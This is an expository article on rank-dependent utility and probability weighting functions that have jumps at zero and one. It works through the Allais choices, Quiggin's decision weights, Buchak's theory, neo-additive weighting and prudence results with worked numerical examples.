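# Rank-dependent utility with jumps in probability weighting: small chances, exploitation and catastrophic risk

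## Expected utility and the rank-dependent alternative

Rank-dependent utility is a rule for choosing between options with uncertain outcomes. It comes from decision theory, the study of how agents choose, or ought to choose, given what they want and how likely they think various outcomes are. The standard rule, maximising expected utility, is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products, and take the option with the highest total. The rank-dependent rule works the same way, except that each value is multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome's rank among the possible outcomes as well as on its probability. The worst outcome can therefore count for more than an equally likely good one. The rule goes back to the economist John Quiggin's *A theory of anticipated utility* (1982). Economists and psychologists have since used it to describe how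 people behave, and some philosophers defend it as an account of how people may reasonably behave. In some versions the weights jump, which means they change abruptly when a good outcome goes from impossible to barely possible, or from nearly certain to certain.

### Expected utility and its axioms

A *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. "$100 with probability 0.5, otherwise nothing" is a lottery, and so is a sure $50. Outcomes can be anything the chooser cares about, not just money. A *utility function*, u, assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the chooser likes better. To find a lottery's expected utility, we multiply each outcome's probability by its utility and add up the results. If u($0) = 0, u($50) = 0.6 and u($100) = 1, the coin flip for $100 has an expected utility of 0.5 and the sure $50 has 0.6, so the chooser takes the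 $50.

It is not obvious that a sensible person has to average in this way. One could look mainly at the worst case, or mark a lottery down for being spread out. The best-known defence of averaging comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 derived it from conditions on preferences between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four of these axioms, which in words come to this:

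- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Continuity*: if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some mixture of X and Z with a high enough chance of X is better than Y. (Versions differ in detail.)
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.

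Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that you would refuse even the tiniest chance of them in exchange for an improvement. A coin flip illustrates the reasoning behind independence. Suppose you prefer a week in Rome to a week in Oslo, and you can choose between two tickets. The first gives you Rome on heads and a book on tails, and the second gives you Oslo on heads and the same book on tails. Your choice matters only if the coin lands heads, and in that case you want Rome, so you should prefer the first ticket, whatever the book is.

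Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility, for some utility function. The preferences determine that function except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. The theorem turned arguments about expected utility into arguments about the axioms. Most have been about independence, because that axiom makes each outcome's utility count in proportion to its probability.

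It also matters throughout whether preferences respect stochastic dominance. One lottery *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a higher chance for some level. A 60% chance of $100 dominates both a 50% chance of $100 and a 60% chance of $90. Preferring the dominated lottery looks like a plain mistake, and theorists who are happy to give up independence generally want to keep dominance. Dominance is the weaker requirement. *A Genuine Rank-Dependent Generalization of the von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theorem* (Abdellaoui 2002) proves that complete and transitive preferences that satisfy independence also respect dominance. The converse is false, since rank-dependent preferences respect dominance but can violate independence.

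### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate expected utility theory without feeling that they have made a mistake. Lara Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* uses the following version, which we can picture as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
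| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people choose L1 over L2 because a 10% chance of $5 million seems better than an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also choose L4, which pays $1 million for certain, over L3.

No utility function fits both choices. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and of $1 million at 1, and write u for the utility of $5 million. Preferring L1 to L2 requires 0.10u > 0.11, so u must exceed 1.1. Preferring L4 to L3 requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.10u, so u must be below 1.1. The table shows where independence fails. Within each pair, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever lottery you pick. Cover that last column and the choice between L1 and L2 is identical to the choice between L3 and L4. (A companion pattern, the common-ratio effect, appears when one shrinks all the winning probabilities in proportion.)

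One response is to call the popular choices irrational. Another keeps expected utility but redescribes the outcomes, so that ticket 1 in L3 pays "nothing, plus the regret of having turned down a certain million", which is worse than the plain nothing in L1. This is probably partly right as psychology, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two standing worries. The first is that if theorists may split outcomes whenever a choice looks inconsistent, the axioms no longer rule anything out. The second is that the finer descriptions require the chooser to have preferences over objects that could not exist. The third response is to replace expected utility with a different rule.

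### What goes wrong with weighting each probability separately

The natural first attempt is to keep utilities unchanged and distort the probabilities. The chooser gives each probability p a weight φ(p) and values a lottery by adding up φ(p) times u(x) over its outcomes. Psychologists were working with formulas of this kind by the late 1940s, and one is central to the original prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose under risk. If φ rises steeply just below p = 1, the Allais choices follow.

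But the same formula can rank a dominated lottery above the one that dominates it. Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, shows this by moving one prize towards another. Suppose φ(p) = p², utility equals money, and a lottery offers a 40% chance of $110, a 40% chance of $100 and a 20% chance of nothing. Its value is 0.16 × 110 + 0.16 × 100 = 33.6. If the top prize falls to $101, the value falls to 32.16. If it falls to $100, the two prizes merge into one with probability 0.8 and weight 0.64, and the value jumps to 64. The formula therefore ranks this last lottery above the original, which dominates it.

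A function that inflates small probabilities leads to the opposite mistake. With φ(p) = √p, a 2% chance of $100 is worth about 14.1. Splitting it into a 1% chance of $100 and a 1% chance of $99 raises the value to 0.1 × 100 + 0.1 × 99 = 19.9, although the split lottery is worse.

Any increasing φ other than a straight line violates φ(p + q) = φ(p) + φ(q) for some p and q, and each violation gives an example like one of the two above. Diecidue and Wakker (2001), in *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility*, make the same point by requiring the weights in every lottery to add up to one. Comparing a lottery that has separate prizes at probabilities p and q with one that has a single prize at p + q then gives φ(p + q) = 1 − φ(1 − p − q) = φ(p) + φ(q). The only function between 0 and 1 that satisfies this everywhere is φ(p) = p. So if each weight depends only on the outcome's own probability,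 the weights add up to one in every lottery only when they equal the probabilities, as in expected utility.

Kahneman and Tversky knew about the difficulty and supposed that people first edit the options, throwing out any that are visibly dominated. This stops people from choosing a dominated lottery over the one that dominates it, but it allows intransitive choices, since they may still prefer the dominated lottery to a third option that they prefer to the dominating one.

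### Quiggin's repair

Quiggin gave up the assumption that equally likely outcomes must get equal weight. People may well treat a 1% chance of ruin, or of a fortune, differently from a 1% chance of a middling outcome. Diecidue and Wakker illustrate the idea with a pessimist who faces equal chances of 30, 20 and 10. Because 10 is the worst outcome, he might give it half his attention, with a third going to the 20 and a sixth to the 30. If the 20 changes to 0, the 10 is no longer the worst outcome and he attends to it less, though its probability is still one third.

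To turn this into a formula, take a *weighting function* w, which never falls as p rises and has w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. Then:

1. List the outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome, find the probability of doing at least that well, and apply w to it.
3. Subtract the figure for the next better outcome. The difference is the outcome's *decision weight*.
4. Multiply each utility by its decision weight and add.

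If outcomes x₁ to xₙ are ranked from best to worst and have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the decision weight of xᵢ is w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁). For the best outcome, the weight is w(p₁).

Here is the procedure for a lottery that pays 100 with probability 0.5, 40 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.2, with w(p) = p² and utility equal to money.

| Outcome | Chance of at least this much | w of that chance | Decision weight | Weight × outcome |
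|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 15.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0 |

The rank-dependent total is 40.6, compared with an expected value of 62. The worst outcome has a probability of 0.2 but a weight of 0.36, and the best has a probability of 0.5 but a weight of only 0.25.

Diecidue and Wakker show that the subtraction in step 3 follows from two assumptions: decision weights add up to one, and each weight depends only on the outcome's probability and rank. Let w(p) be the weight of a best outcome with probability p. If we replace the top few outcomes of a lottery with a single prize, every outcome below keeps its probability and rank, and so its weight. Since the weights still add up to one, the prize's weight must equal the total weight of the outcomes it replaced. That total is therefore w of their combined probability. The weight of any one outcome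 is then the difference between two such totals.

Buchak prefers an equivalent way to do the sum. It starts with the worst outcome, which the chooser is sure to get at least, and adds each step up to a better outcome, weighted by w of the probability of getting at least that outcome. In the example, the chooser has 0 for certain, gains 40 with probability 0.8, and gains a further 60 with probability 0.5, which gives 0 + 0.64 × 40 + 0.25 × 60 = 40.6. This form makes it easy to see that the formula respects dominance. Improving a lottery means raising the chance of reaching some level of outcome, and since w never decreases, no term in the sum can go down. If w is strictly increasing, the total goes up. If w is flat in places, the chooser may be indifferent to some improvements but will never prefer the unimproved lottery.

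The shape of w describes an attitude to risk. When w is convex, growing steeper towards certainty as p² does, an outcome of a given probability gets more weight the lower it ranks. With w(p) = p², an outcome of probability 0.01 gets a weight of 0.0001 if it is the best in the lottery and 0.0199 if it is the worst. A concave w gives more weight to higher-ranked outcomes. Experiments often suggest an inverse-S curve, concave near zero and convex further up, which puts extra weight on the best and worst outcomes and less on those in between. In *Probability and Risk*, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2012) warn against the common mistake of inferring from this curve that people overweight all small probabilities. Whether they do depends on the outcome's rank.

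We return to the Allais choices, still with w(p) = p² and with utilities of 0, 1 and u. L1 is worth 0.01u and L2 is worth 0.0121, so the chooser takes L1 if u is above 1.21. L3 is worth 0.01u + (0.9801 − 0.01) = 0.01u + 0.9701, so the certain million is better if u is below 2.99. Any u between 1.21 and 2.99 therefore gives the popular pattern, whereas no value of u does under expected utility. The pattern still depends on u as well as w, since someone with this w who valued $5 million at five times $1 million (u = 5) would turn the certain million down.

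More generally, the popular pattern requires w(1) − w(0.99) to be larger than w(0.11) − w(0.10), so the last percentage point before certainty must count for more than the eleventh. With w(p) = p², the two differences are 0.0199 and 0.0021. Buchak writes that the pattern requires a convex function, but the condition she derives in a footnote is this weaker one, which compares only two short intervals. An inverse-S curve can satisfy it, and so can a function that is linear below certainty and jumps up at certainty.

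Questions later arose about the mathematics of Quiggin's paper, which gave axioms for the rule. *The axiomatic basis of anticipated utility (1994)* answers these questions with only a minor change to the axioms.

### Yaari, cumulative prospect theory and Buchak

Three later theories use the same formula for different purposes. In 1987 Menahem Yaari proposed the dual theory, in which utility is proportional to money. Risk aversion then comes entirely from w rather than from the diminishing value of extra money, as it does under expected utility, so a person who values the second $50 as much as the first may still refuse a fair coin flip. The dual theory is less general than Quiggin's because it assumes the utility function instead of deriving one from preferences, but it shows what probability weighting can explain alone.

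Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, repairs the 1979 theory with Quiggin's method and keeps the idea that people see outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. As Fehr-Duda and Epper set it out, the chooser splits a lottery into gains and losses and values each part separately. The weighting function for gains applies to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, and the one for losses to the chance of doing at least as badly. Both the weighting and utility functions may differ between gains and losses. The split can change a lottery's value, as in a coin flip between winning and losing $100. If w(p) = p² and utility equals money, rank-dependent utility gives the win a weight of 0.25 and the loss 0.75, for a total of −50. If cumulative prospect theory uses p² for both gains and losses, each outcome gets a weight of 0.25, for a total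 of zero. The weights for a lottery with both gains and losses therefore need not add up to one.

Yaari's and Quiggin's theories take the probabilities as given, and cumulative prospect theory is meant to describe behaviour. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory uses the same formula, but it is a theory of rationality, and its probabilities are the chooser's own degrees of belief. She calls the weighting function the risk function and argues that a rational person may have any of a wide range of risk functions, of which the straight line of expected utility is only one. According to *Buchak on risk and rationality*, an exposition of her book, in that book she takes the function to be strictly increasing and continuous. Abdellaoui's formal definition of rank-dependent utility includes the same two conditions. In both cases the continuity condition excludes jumps, although the formula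 also works with them.

### Buchak's reason for letting rank matter

The argument begins with two people, Alice and Bob, who both prefer a sure $50 to a coin flip for $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he doesn't want to risk getting nothing. Expected utility theorists have to say that extra money matters less and less to both of them, which seems right about Alice but wrong about Bob.

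Many decision theorists will not be persuaded by this. On their view a utility function only summarises someone's preferences, so if a curved function reproduces Bob's choices, it is his utility function, whatever he says about enjoying money. Buchak replies that for many people no utility function reproduces their choices. The Allais pattern is one example. Another comes from the economist Matthew Rabin, who proved in 2000 that an expected-utility maximiser who turns down a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down a flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, however large. Hardly anyone would refuse the second flip whatever the prize. With probability weighting, someone can refuse the small bet and still accept the larger one if the prize is big enough. If Bob counts gains and losses in plain dollars and has w(0.5) = 0.45, he refuses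 the small bet, since 0.45 × 110 is less than 0.55 × 100, but he will risk $1,000 for any prize above about $1,222.

This shows that people like Bob exist, but not that they are rational. To argue that they are, Buchak considers what it is to take means to one's ends. A chooser has to settle how much she values various results and how likely each act is to bring them about. Buchak argues that the chooser must also decide how far to accept a risk of something worse in exchange for a chance of something better, as when one act guarantees a fairly good result and another offers a chance at a much better one. Two people can agree about every value and every probability and still differ on this. Expected utility theorists give everyone the same answer, and Buchak thinks they need to justify it.

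An important part of her case is that Bob is not deceiving himself about the odds. A pessimist who thinks bad things are more likely just because they are bad would also put extra weight on the worst outcome, but because of a fault in his beliefs. One of her axioms rules this out by requiring that if Bob would rather stake the better of two prizes on one event than on another, he would do so whatever the prizes are and whatever he gets if neither event happens. His bets then reveal stable probabilities, and the extra weight he puts on the worst outcome comes from how he pursues his goals.

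The argument shows that expected utility needs a defence. It doesn't settle whether there is one, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several candidates. Some people find independence obvious when they consider it directly, as in the example of Rome and Oslo. Others object that people who violate independence value the same outcome differently in different settings, that they sometimes refuse free information, or that they make plans and then want to abandon them. The last objection has attracted the most discussion, because such changes of mind seem to expose people to money pumps, series of trades that leave them worse off whatever happens.

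### What remains of independence

Rank-dependent choosers still satisfy independence when the options all rank the possible states of the world in the same order. Such options are called *comonotonic*, which means that if one option pays more in one state than in another, no other option pays less in the first state than in the second.

Under rank-dependent utility, a state's decision weight depends on its probability and on where its outcome ranks among the possible outcomes. If every option in a set ranks the states in the same order, each state's weight is the same for every option, and the weights behave exactly like probabilities. Diecidue and Wakker point out that within such a set, the rule coincides with expected utility and satisfies all the same axioms.

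The ticket table shows why the order of outcomes matters. In L1 and L2, tickets 12–100 pay nothing, so ticket 1 is never worse than they are. Giving ticket 1 a million raises the chance of winning at least that much from 10% to 11%, and with w(p) = p² this improvement has a weight of 0.0021. In L3, tickets 12–100 pay a million and ticket 1 is the worst ticket. The same improvement now raises the chance from 99% to 100% and has a weight of 0.0199, more than nine times as much. The seemingly irrelevant column changes this weight by changing ticket 1's rank. Suppose instead that tickets 12–100 pay $5 million in both lotteries of a pair, and that this is raised to $10 million in both. Those tickets stay at the top of the order, so every weight stays the same and the preference cannot reverse.

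Buchak makes the same point with coin flips. In her example, a person is indifferent between (heads $10, tails $150) and (heads $0, tails $170), so an extra $10 on heads makes up for losing $20 on tails. The person is also indifferent between (heads $110, tails $150) and (heads $100, tails $170), and between (heads $10, tails $50) and (heads $0, tails $70). Expected utility then requires indifference between (heads $110, tails $50) and (heads $100, tails $70), but the person prefers the second. Heads is the worse outcome in the first three comparisons and the better outcome in the last, where an extra $10 on heads matters less to the person. Someone with utility equal to money and w(0.5) = 1/3 has these four attitudes, and values the last two gambles at 70 and 80.

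Yaari draws the line here because options that order the states differently can hedge one another. Suppose one bet pays $30 on heads and $10 on tails, and a second pays $10 on heads and $30 on tails. With w(p) = p² and utility equal to money, each is worth 15. A mix of half of each pays $20 for certain, which is worth 20, because each bet pays more when the other pays less. Bets that both pay more on heads cannot hedge each other in this way. An equal mix of the first bet and one that pays $50 on heads and $10 on tails is worth 17.5, midway between their values of 15 and 20. Someone who cares about the spread of outcomes has a reason to value a mix above the average of its two bets when they order the states differently, but not when they order them the same way.

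Abdellaoui finds a counterpart of this restricted independence that refers only to probabilities. He drops the independence axiom, keeps completeness, transitivity, continuity and dominance, and adds probability trade-off consistency. Under this condition, if some choices reveal that going from 99% to 100% matters more to the chooser than going from 10% to 11%, no other choices may reveal the reverse, whatever the prizes. He proves that these conditions hold exactly when the chooser follows the rank-dependent rule with a continuous and strictly increasing w. The Allais choices satisfy trade-off consistency, and researchers can test it with only three different prizes and without first measuring utilities.

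## What a jump in the weighting function does

The simplest way to add the jumps that Buchak and Abdellaoui exclude is to keep w straight in the middle and let it jump at each end. Set w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1, and for every probability in between let

w(p) = a + (1 − a − b)p,

where a and b are at least 0 and add up to at most 1. As soon as a good outcome becomes possible, w rises at once from 0 to a. At the other end it stays below 1 − b until the outcome is certain, and then jumps to 1. Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant (2003), in *Choice under Uncertainty with the Best and Worst in Mind*, call this *neo-additive* weighting, short for "non-extreme-outcome-additive". The worked examples from here on use one agent, *the example agent*, with a = 0.05, b = 0.10 and, unless stated otherwise, utility equal to money.

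### Best, worst and average

Take a lottery and find its decision weights by the steps in the previous section. The best outcome, with probability p₁, gets w(p₁) = a + (1 − a − b)p₁. For an outcome in the middle we subtract one value of w from another. Both contain a, which cancels, and (1 − a − b)pᵢ remains. The worst outcome gets what is left over from 1, which is 1 − [a + (1 − a − b)(1 − pₙ)] = b + (1 − a − b)pₙ. So the rule shrinks every probability by the same factor, then adds a to the weight of the best outcome and b to the weight of the worst. Multiplying by the utilities and adding up gives

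value = a × best utility + b × worst utility + (1 − a − b) × expected utility.

A sure thing is its own best, worst and average outcome, so its value is just its utility.

Here is the example agent's valuation of the lottery from the first section.

| Outcome | Probability | Decision weight | Weight × outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 + 0.425 = 0.475 | 47.5 |
| 40 | 0.3 | 0.255 | 10.2 |
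| 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 + 0.17 = 0.27 | 0 |

The total is 57.7. The identity gives the same answer faster: 0.05 × 100 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.85 × 62 = 57.7.

The extra weights a and b stay the same size however unlikely the outcome is, so they matter most for small probabilities. A 1% chance gets a weight of 0.0585 if the outcome is the best in the lottery, 0.1085 if it is the worst and 0.0085 if it is neither. Chateauneuf and colleagues show that the best outcome gets more weight than its probability whenever that probability is below a/(a + b), and the worst outcome does whenever its probability is below b/(a + b). For the example agent, these thresholds are one third and two thirds. The agent is therefore optimistic about unlikely good outcomes and pessimistic about unlikely bad ones, which is why these writers call a and b degrees of optimism and pessimism.

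### When only the extremes count

Some familiar decision rules are limiting cases. If b = 1, only the worst outcome matters. This is *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If a = 1, only the best outcome matters, which is *maximax*. If a + b = 1, the value is a weighted average of only the best and worst utilities, which is the *Hurwicz criterion*. The lottery above is worth 0 under maximin, 100 under maximax, and 33.3 under a Hurwicz criterion that gives the best outcome a third of the weight.

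These rules require knowing only which outcomes are possible, not their probabilities. In the published version of their paper, *Choice under uncertainty with the best and worst in mind* (2007), Chateauneuf and his co-authors describe neo-additive weighting as a mixture of these rules and expected utility. For the example agent, the mixture is 85% expected utility and 15% Hurwicz criterion, with a third of that 15% going to the best outcome. This again gives 0.85 × 62 + 0.15 × 33.3 = 57.7.

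The mixture allows a reading of a and b that differs from Buchak's. Suppose someone only partly trusts the stated probabilities. She relies on them for 85% of the total probability and thinks the other 15% could fall anywhere. The lottery's expected value is 52.7 in the worst case, where the 15% all falls on 0, and 67.7 in the best case, where it all falls on 100. If she gives the worst case twice the weight of the best, she arrives at 57.7. Chateauneuf and colleagues show that every neo-additive valuation has an equivalent of this kind. *Worst-case expected utility* (2015) derives a special case of their model from a related idea, and presents assuming a worst-case scenario as a way to cope with contingencies that the chooser has not foreseen.

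The readings differ on whether the worst outcome should get extra weight when nobody doubts the odds, as with a fair die. Distrust of the probabilities gives no reason for extra weight in that case. Buchak's Bob would still add it, because the extra weight he gives the worst outcome has nothing to do with his beliefs. So it matters which reading someone has in mind when they defend a jump, even though the formula is the same.

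### A fixed charge for giving up certainty

Suppose the example agent can choose between 99 for sure and a lottery that pays 100 with probability p and otherwise nothing. The lottery is worth 5 + 85p, which is less than 90 for any p below 1, so the agent takes the sure 99 even if the chance of getting nothing is one in a billion. This violates the continuity axiom. Because 100 is better than 99 and 99 is better than 0, the axiom requires the agent to prefer the lottery for some p below 1.

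The jump at zero breaks the mirror image of the axiom, which says that a mixture with a low enough chance of 100 should be worse than a given middling outcome. The example agent would give up a sure 5 for any chance of 100, however slight.

The example agent refuses the nearly certain 100, but it doesn't regard 0 as infinitely bad. If the prize rises from 100 to 150, it accepts the risk of getting nothing whenever its chance of winning is above about 72%. The jump lowers the value by a fixed amount as soon as a new worst outcome becomes possible. That amount is b times the gap between the best and worst outcomes, which is 10 here. Moving from a sure 100 to a 1% chance of 0 therefore lowers the value by 10.85, while going from 1% to 2% lowers it by only 0.85.

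The charge grows with the gap. If the bad outcome is a loss of 1,000 instead of 0, a nearly certain 100 is worth about −10, and the agent would rather have nothing for sure. (Gaps of this kind can also leave an agent open to a money pump, which a later section takes up.)

Because an outcome can lower an option's value this much at any probability, it matters a great deal which outcomes count as possible. Chateauneuf and his co-authors treat possibility as separate from probability. A dart thrown at a board has zero probability of hitting any particular point, yet it has to hit some point. In their model, an event with zero probability can still receive the extra weight a or b if it contains the best or worst outcome, unless the agent treats the event as impossible. Someone who applies the rule therefore has to list the possible outcomes as well as supply the probabilities, and adding one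 remote disaster to the list can change the decision.

### A jump or a very steep curve

The jumps at 0 and 1 are pure cases of the effects that Tversky and Wakker (1995), in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, describe for continuous weighting functions that are steep near the ends. In their theory, a given increase in probability counts for more if it starts from zero or ends at certainty than if it falls somewhere in between. They measure the effect at zero by w(p) + w(q) − w(p + q), which is the weight of a probability q starting from zero minus the weight it adds to p. Under expected utility this difference is zero. Under neo-additive weighting it equals a for all positive p and q that add up to less than 1, and the corresponding difference at the top end equals b.

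A jump and a steep curve differ only in how they treat very remote possibilities, so they are hard to tell apart in most choices. A continuous weighting function could match the example agent's for every probability from 0.1% to 99.9% and run in a straight line from there to each corner. An agent with that function would choose as the example agent does whenever a choice involved only chances in that range, certainty and impossibility. But unlike the example agent, it would prefer the lottery between 100 and 0 to a sure 99 once the chance of getting nothing fell below about one in 10,000.

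### Independence fails as well, but dominance survives

The example agent prefers the sure 99 to a 99.99% chance of 100, which it values at 89.99. The preference reverses if each option is mixed half and half with nothing. The agent then values a 50% chance of 99 at 47.03 and a 49.995% chance of 100 at 47.50. In the original choice, only the lottery could yield 0 and was penalized for it. After the mixing, both options can yield 0 and both are penalized, so the agent chooses the one with the slightly higher expected value.

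The agent violates independence and continuity only when lotteries differ in their possible outcomes. Webb and Zank (2011), in *Accounting for Optimism and Pessimism in Expected Utility*, point out that two lotteries with the same possible outcomes have the same best and worst outcomes, so the terms for those outcomes cancel and expected utility determines the choice.

A condition in *Parametric Weighting Functions* (Diecidue, Schmidt and Zank, 2006) helps show where a neo-additive agent can violate independence. Independence implies that raising the chance of reaching some level of outcome by the same amount in two lotteries doesn't change the preference between them. A neo-additive agent satisfies this as long as the increase doesn't make that level newly possible, or newly certain, in only one of the lotteries.

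Webb and Zank prove that an agent with a jump cannot violate only one of the two axioms, independence and continuity, at least for complete and transitive preferences over lotteries with finitely many outcomes. If such preferences satisfy independence everywhere, and continuity among lotteries with the same possible outcomes, they satisfy continuity everywhere and so follow expected utility. If they instead satisfy continuity and dominance everywhere, and independence among lotteries with the same possible outcomes, they satisfy independence everywhere and again follow expected utility. An agent must therefore violate both axioms if it respects dominance and maximises expected utility among lotteries with the same possible outcomes, but departs from expected utility overall.

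Preferences respect dominance as long as a + b is less than 1. If one lottery dominates another, its best and worst outcomes are at least as good and its expected utility is higher. None of the three terms of the identity is then smaller, and the expected-utility term is strictly larger. This requires the expected-utility term to have positive weight, which means that w must keep rising between the jumps.

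Under the Hurwicz criterion w is flat between the jumps and that term disappears. A 90% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of 100, with nothing otherwise, then have the same value, although the first dominates the second. The example agent puts them 68 apart. (A function can also be flat over just part of its range, near zero for instance, and then it ignores small chances.)

### Where the rule comes from

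Doubts about how weights behave near 0 and 1 date back to the original version of prospect theory. Nardon and Pianca (2015), in *Probability weighting functions*, recall that Kahneman and Tversky did not define their 1979 weighting function for probabilities close to 0 or 1, because they thought it might not be well behaved there. Abdellaoui, l'Haridon and Zank (2009), in *Separating Curvature and Elevation*, list several later theories with jumps, including a 1985 one by David Bell. Bell's explanation was that people dread disappointment and enjoy elation, so they attend to how a result compares with what else might have happened. The straight line with two jumps also appears in a 2002 paper by Graham Loomes, Peter Moffatt and Robert Sugden, and Nardon and Pianca credit it to them.

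Chateauneuf and colleagues trace the development of axioms for such rules. In 1988 Itzhak Gilboa and Jean-Yves Jaffray independently found conditions under which a lottery's value depends only on its expected utility and the utility of its worst outcome, and increases with both. Neo-additive weighting with a = 0 is the case where that value is a weighted average of the two. Gilboa's and Jaffray's rules allow only for pessimism. In 1992 Michèle Cohen added the best outcome and gave axioms for a weighted average of all three quantities, which is the identity derived above.

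Cohen's axioms concern lotteries with known probabilities. Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant wanted a version for bets on events without given probabilities, such as elections. They start from a *capacity*, a function that gives each event a weight between 0 and 1 and never gives a larger event less weight, but whose weights need not add up as probabilities do. Their main condition is that adding an event to a bet increases the bet's weight by the same amount whatever the bet already covers, as long as it already covers something and the addition doesn't make winning certain. If the example agent bets on a draw from ten equally likely tickets, the first ticket the bet covers has a weight of 0.135, each of the next eight adds 0.085, and the last adds 0.185. Given this condition and two more that put the extra weight on the best and worst outcomes, the capacity must be neo-additive. If the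 agent regards at least three events as neither impossible nor certain, the capacity also uniquely determines a, b and the agent's probabilities.

Webb and Zank return to known probabilities and assume less about the outcomes. Earlier axioms needed a rich set of outcomes, such as amounts of money, but theirs also work for outcomes like states of health, which don't come in a fine scale. Requiring independence and continuity only within each group of lotteries with the same possible outcomes would not be enough, because nothing would connect one group with another. Someone could maximise expected utility within every group but use a different utility function in each.

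The missing condition is consistency in optimism and pessimism. Among lotteries with the same worst outcome, a neo-additive agent maximises expected utility plus a/(1 − a − b) times the best utility. For the example agent this multiplier is about 0.059, so raising the best possible prize by 100 makes up for a loss of 5.9 in expected value. Webb and Zank treat the multiplier as the measure of optimism. It must stay the same whatever the size and probability of the best prize, and a similar multiplier for the worst outcome, about 0.118 for the example agent, must be equally stable. People might well fail this condition even if they treat certainty and impossibility as special. For example, someone who gets a thrill from a possible million but none from a possible ten pounds has a jump at zero whose size depends on the prize, so no single value of a describes her preferences.

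### Why prudence leaves room only for a jump at one

So far a and b have been treated alike, but a recent theorem distinguishes them. It concerns *prudence*, which economists use to explain why people save more when their future income becomes less certain. Suppose you will have 60 if a coin lands heads and 70 if it lands tails. In one of the two cases, you must also take a gamble that gains you 30 with probability 2/3 and loses you 60 with probability 1/3, averaging zero. A prudent person chooses to take the gamble on tails, when they have more money.

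| Where the gamble falls | Probability 1/3 | Probability 1/2 | Probability 1/6 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 90 | 70 | 0 | 65 |
| Tails | 100 | 60 | 10 | 65 |

Suppose a person has w(p) = p² and utility equal to money. Because w is convex, this person dislikes every increase in spread that leaves the average unchanged. But they would rather bear the gamble when poorer, since the rank-dependent total is 50.8 with the gamble on heads and 49.2 with it on tails. An agent whose weighting function has a jump of 0.10 at one and no jump at zero makes the prudent choice, which is to bear the gamble when richer, because the total is then 59.5 rather than 58.5.

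Wang and Wu (2025), in *Prudence and higher-order risk attitudes in the rank-dependent utility model*, prove that this result does not depend on the particular numbers. Whatever the utility function, a rank-dependent chooser is prudent in every such case only if w is a straight line below certainty, with at most a jump at one, or if the chooser follows maximin. In the first case, w(p) = (1 − b)p for every p below 1, and a lottery is worth (1 − b) times its expected utility plus b times its worst utility. Utility must also increase at a falling rate, and the rate must never fall faster as outcomes improve. For the further attitudes in the same series, such as temperance, the requirement on w is the same but the condition on utility is stricter.

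A chooser who is prudent in this sense can't have a jump at zero. Such a chooser must also dislike spreads, which requires a convex w, and a convex w never rises above the diagonal. The example agent, which has a small jump at zero, would swap a sure 1 for a 1% chance of 100, because that gamble has the same average but is worth 5.85 to it.

Comparing two lotteries shows why w must also be straight below 1. Both give a very bad outcome with probability 1 − α and divide the remaining probability equally between a base outcome and a slightly better one. They differ only in which of these two outcomes has a gamble added to it. The gamble averages zero, with a probable small gain and a rare large loss. If the chooser always prefers to add it to the better outcome, even as the stakes shrink and the loss becomes rarer, then 2w(α/2) must be at least w(α). But because w is convex, w(α) must also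 be at least 2w(α/2). The two are therefore equal for every α below 1, and a convex function with that property is a straight line from zero. The argument doesn't restrict w at 1, because the shared bad outcome keeps α below 1.

Louis Eeckhoudt, Roger Laeven and Harris Schlesinger had earlier found that prudence rules out any probability weighting when utility equals money. But they assumed that w is smooth, which excludes jumps.

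The theorem gives anyone who finds prudence compelling a reason to reject p² and every other curved weighting function, including Buchak's convex ones. But it gives them no reason to prefer a jump at one to expected utility, which is also prudent with the right utility function. Prudence is therefore no reason to set b at 0.10 rather than zero.

### Infinite weight on the worst outcome

Maximin, which remained on Wang and Wu's list, has the defect of ignoring everything except the worst outcome. Buchak excludes it from her theory for this reason. On her account of taking means to ends, a better result in any possible case should count in an option's favour, but under maximin most such improvements make no difference. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, looks for a rule that gives the worst outcome absolute priority and still counts every such improvement.

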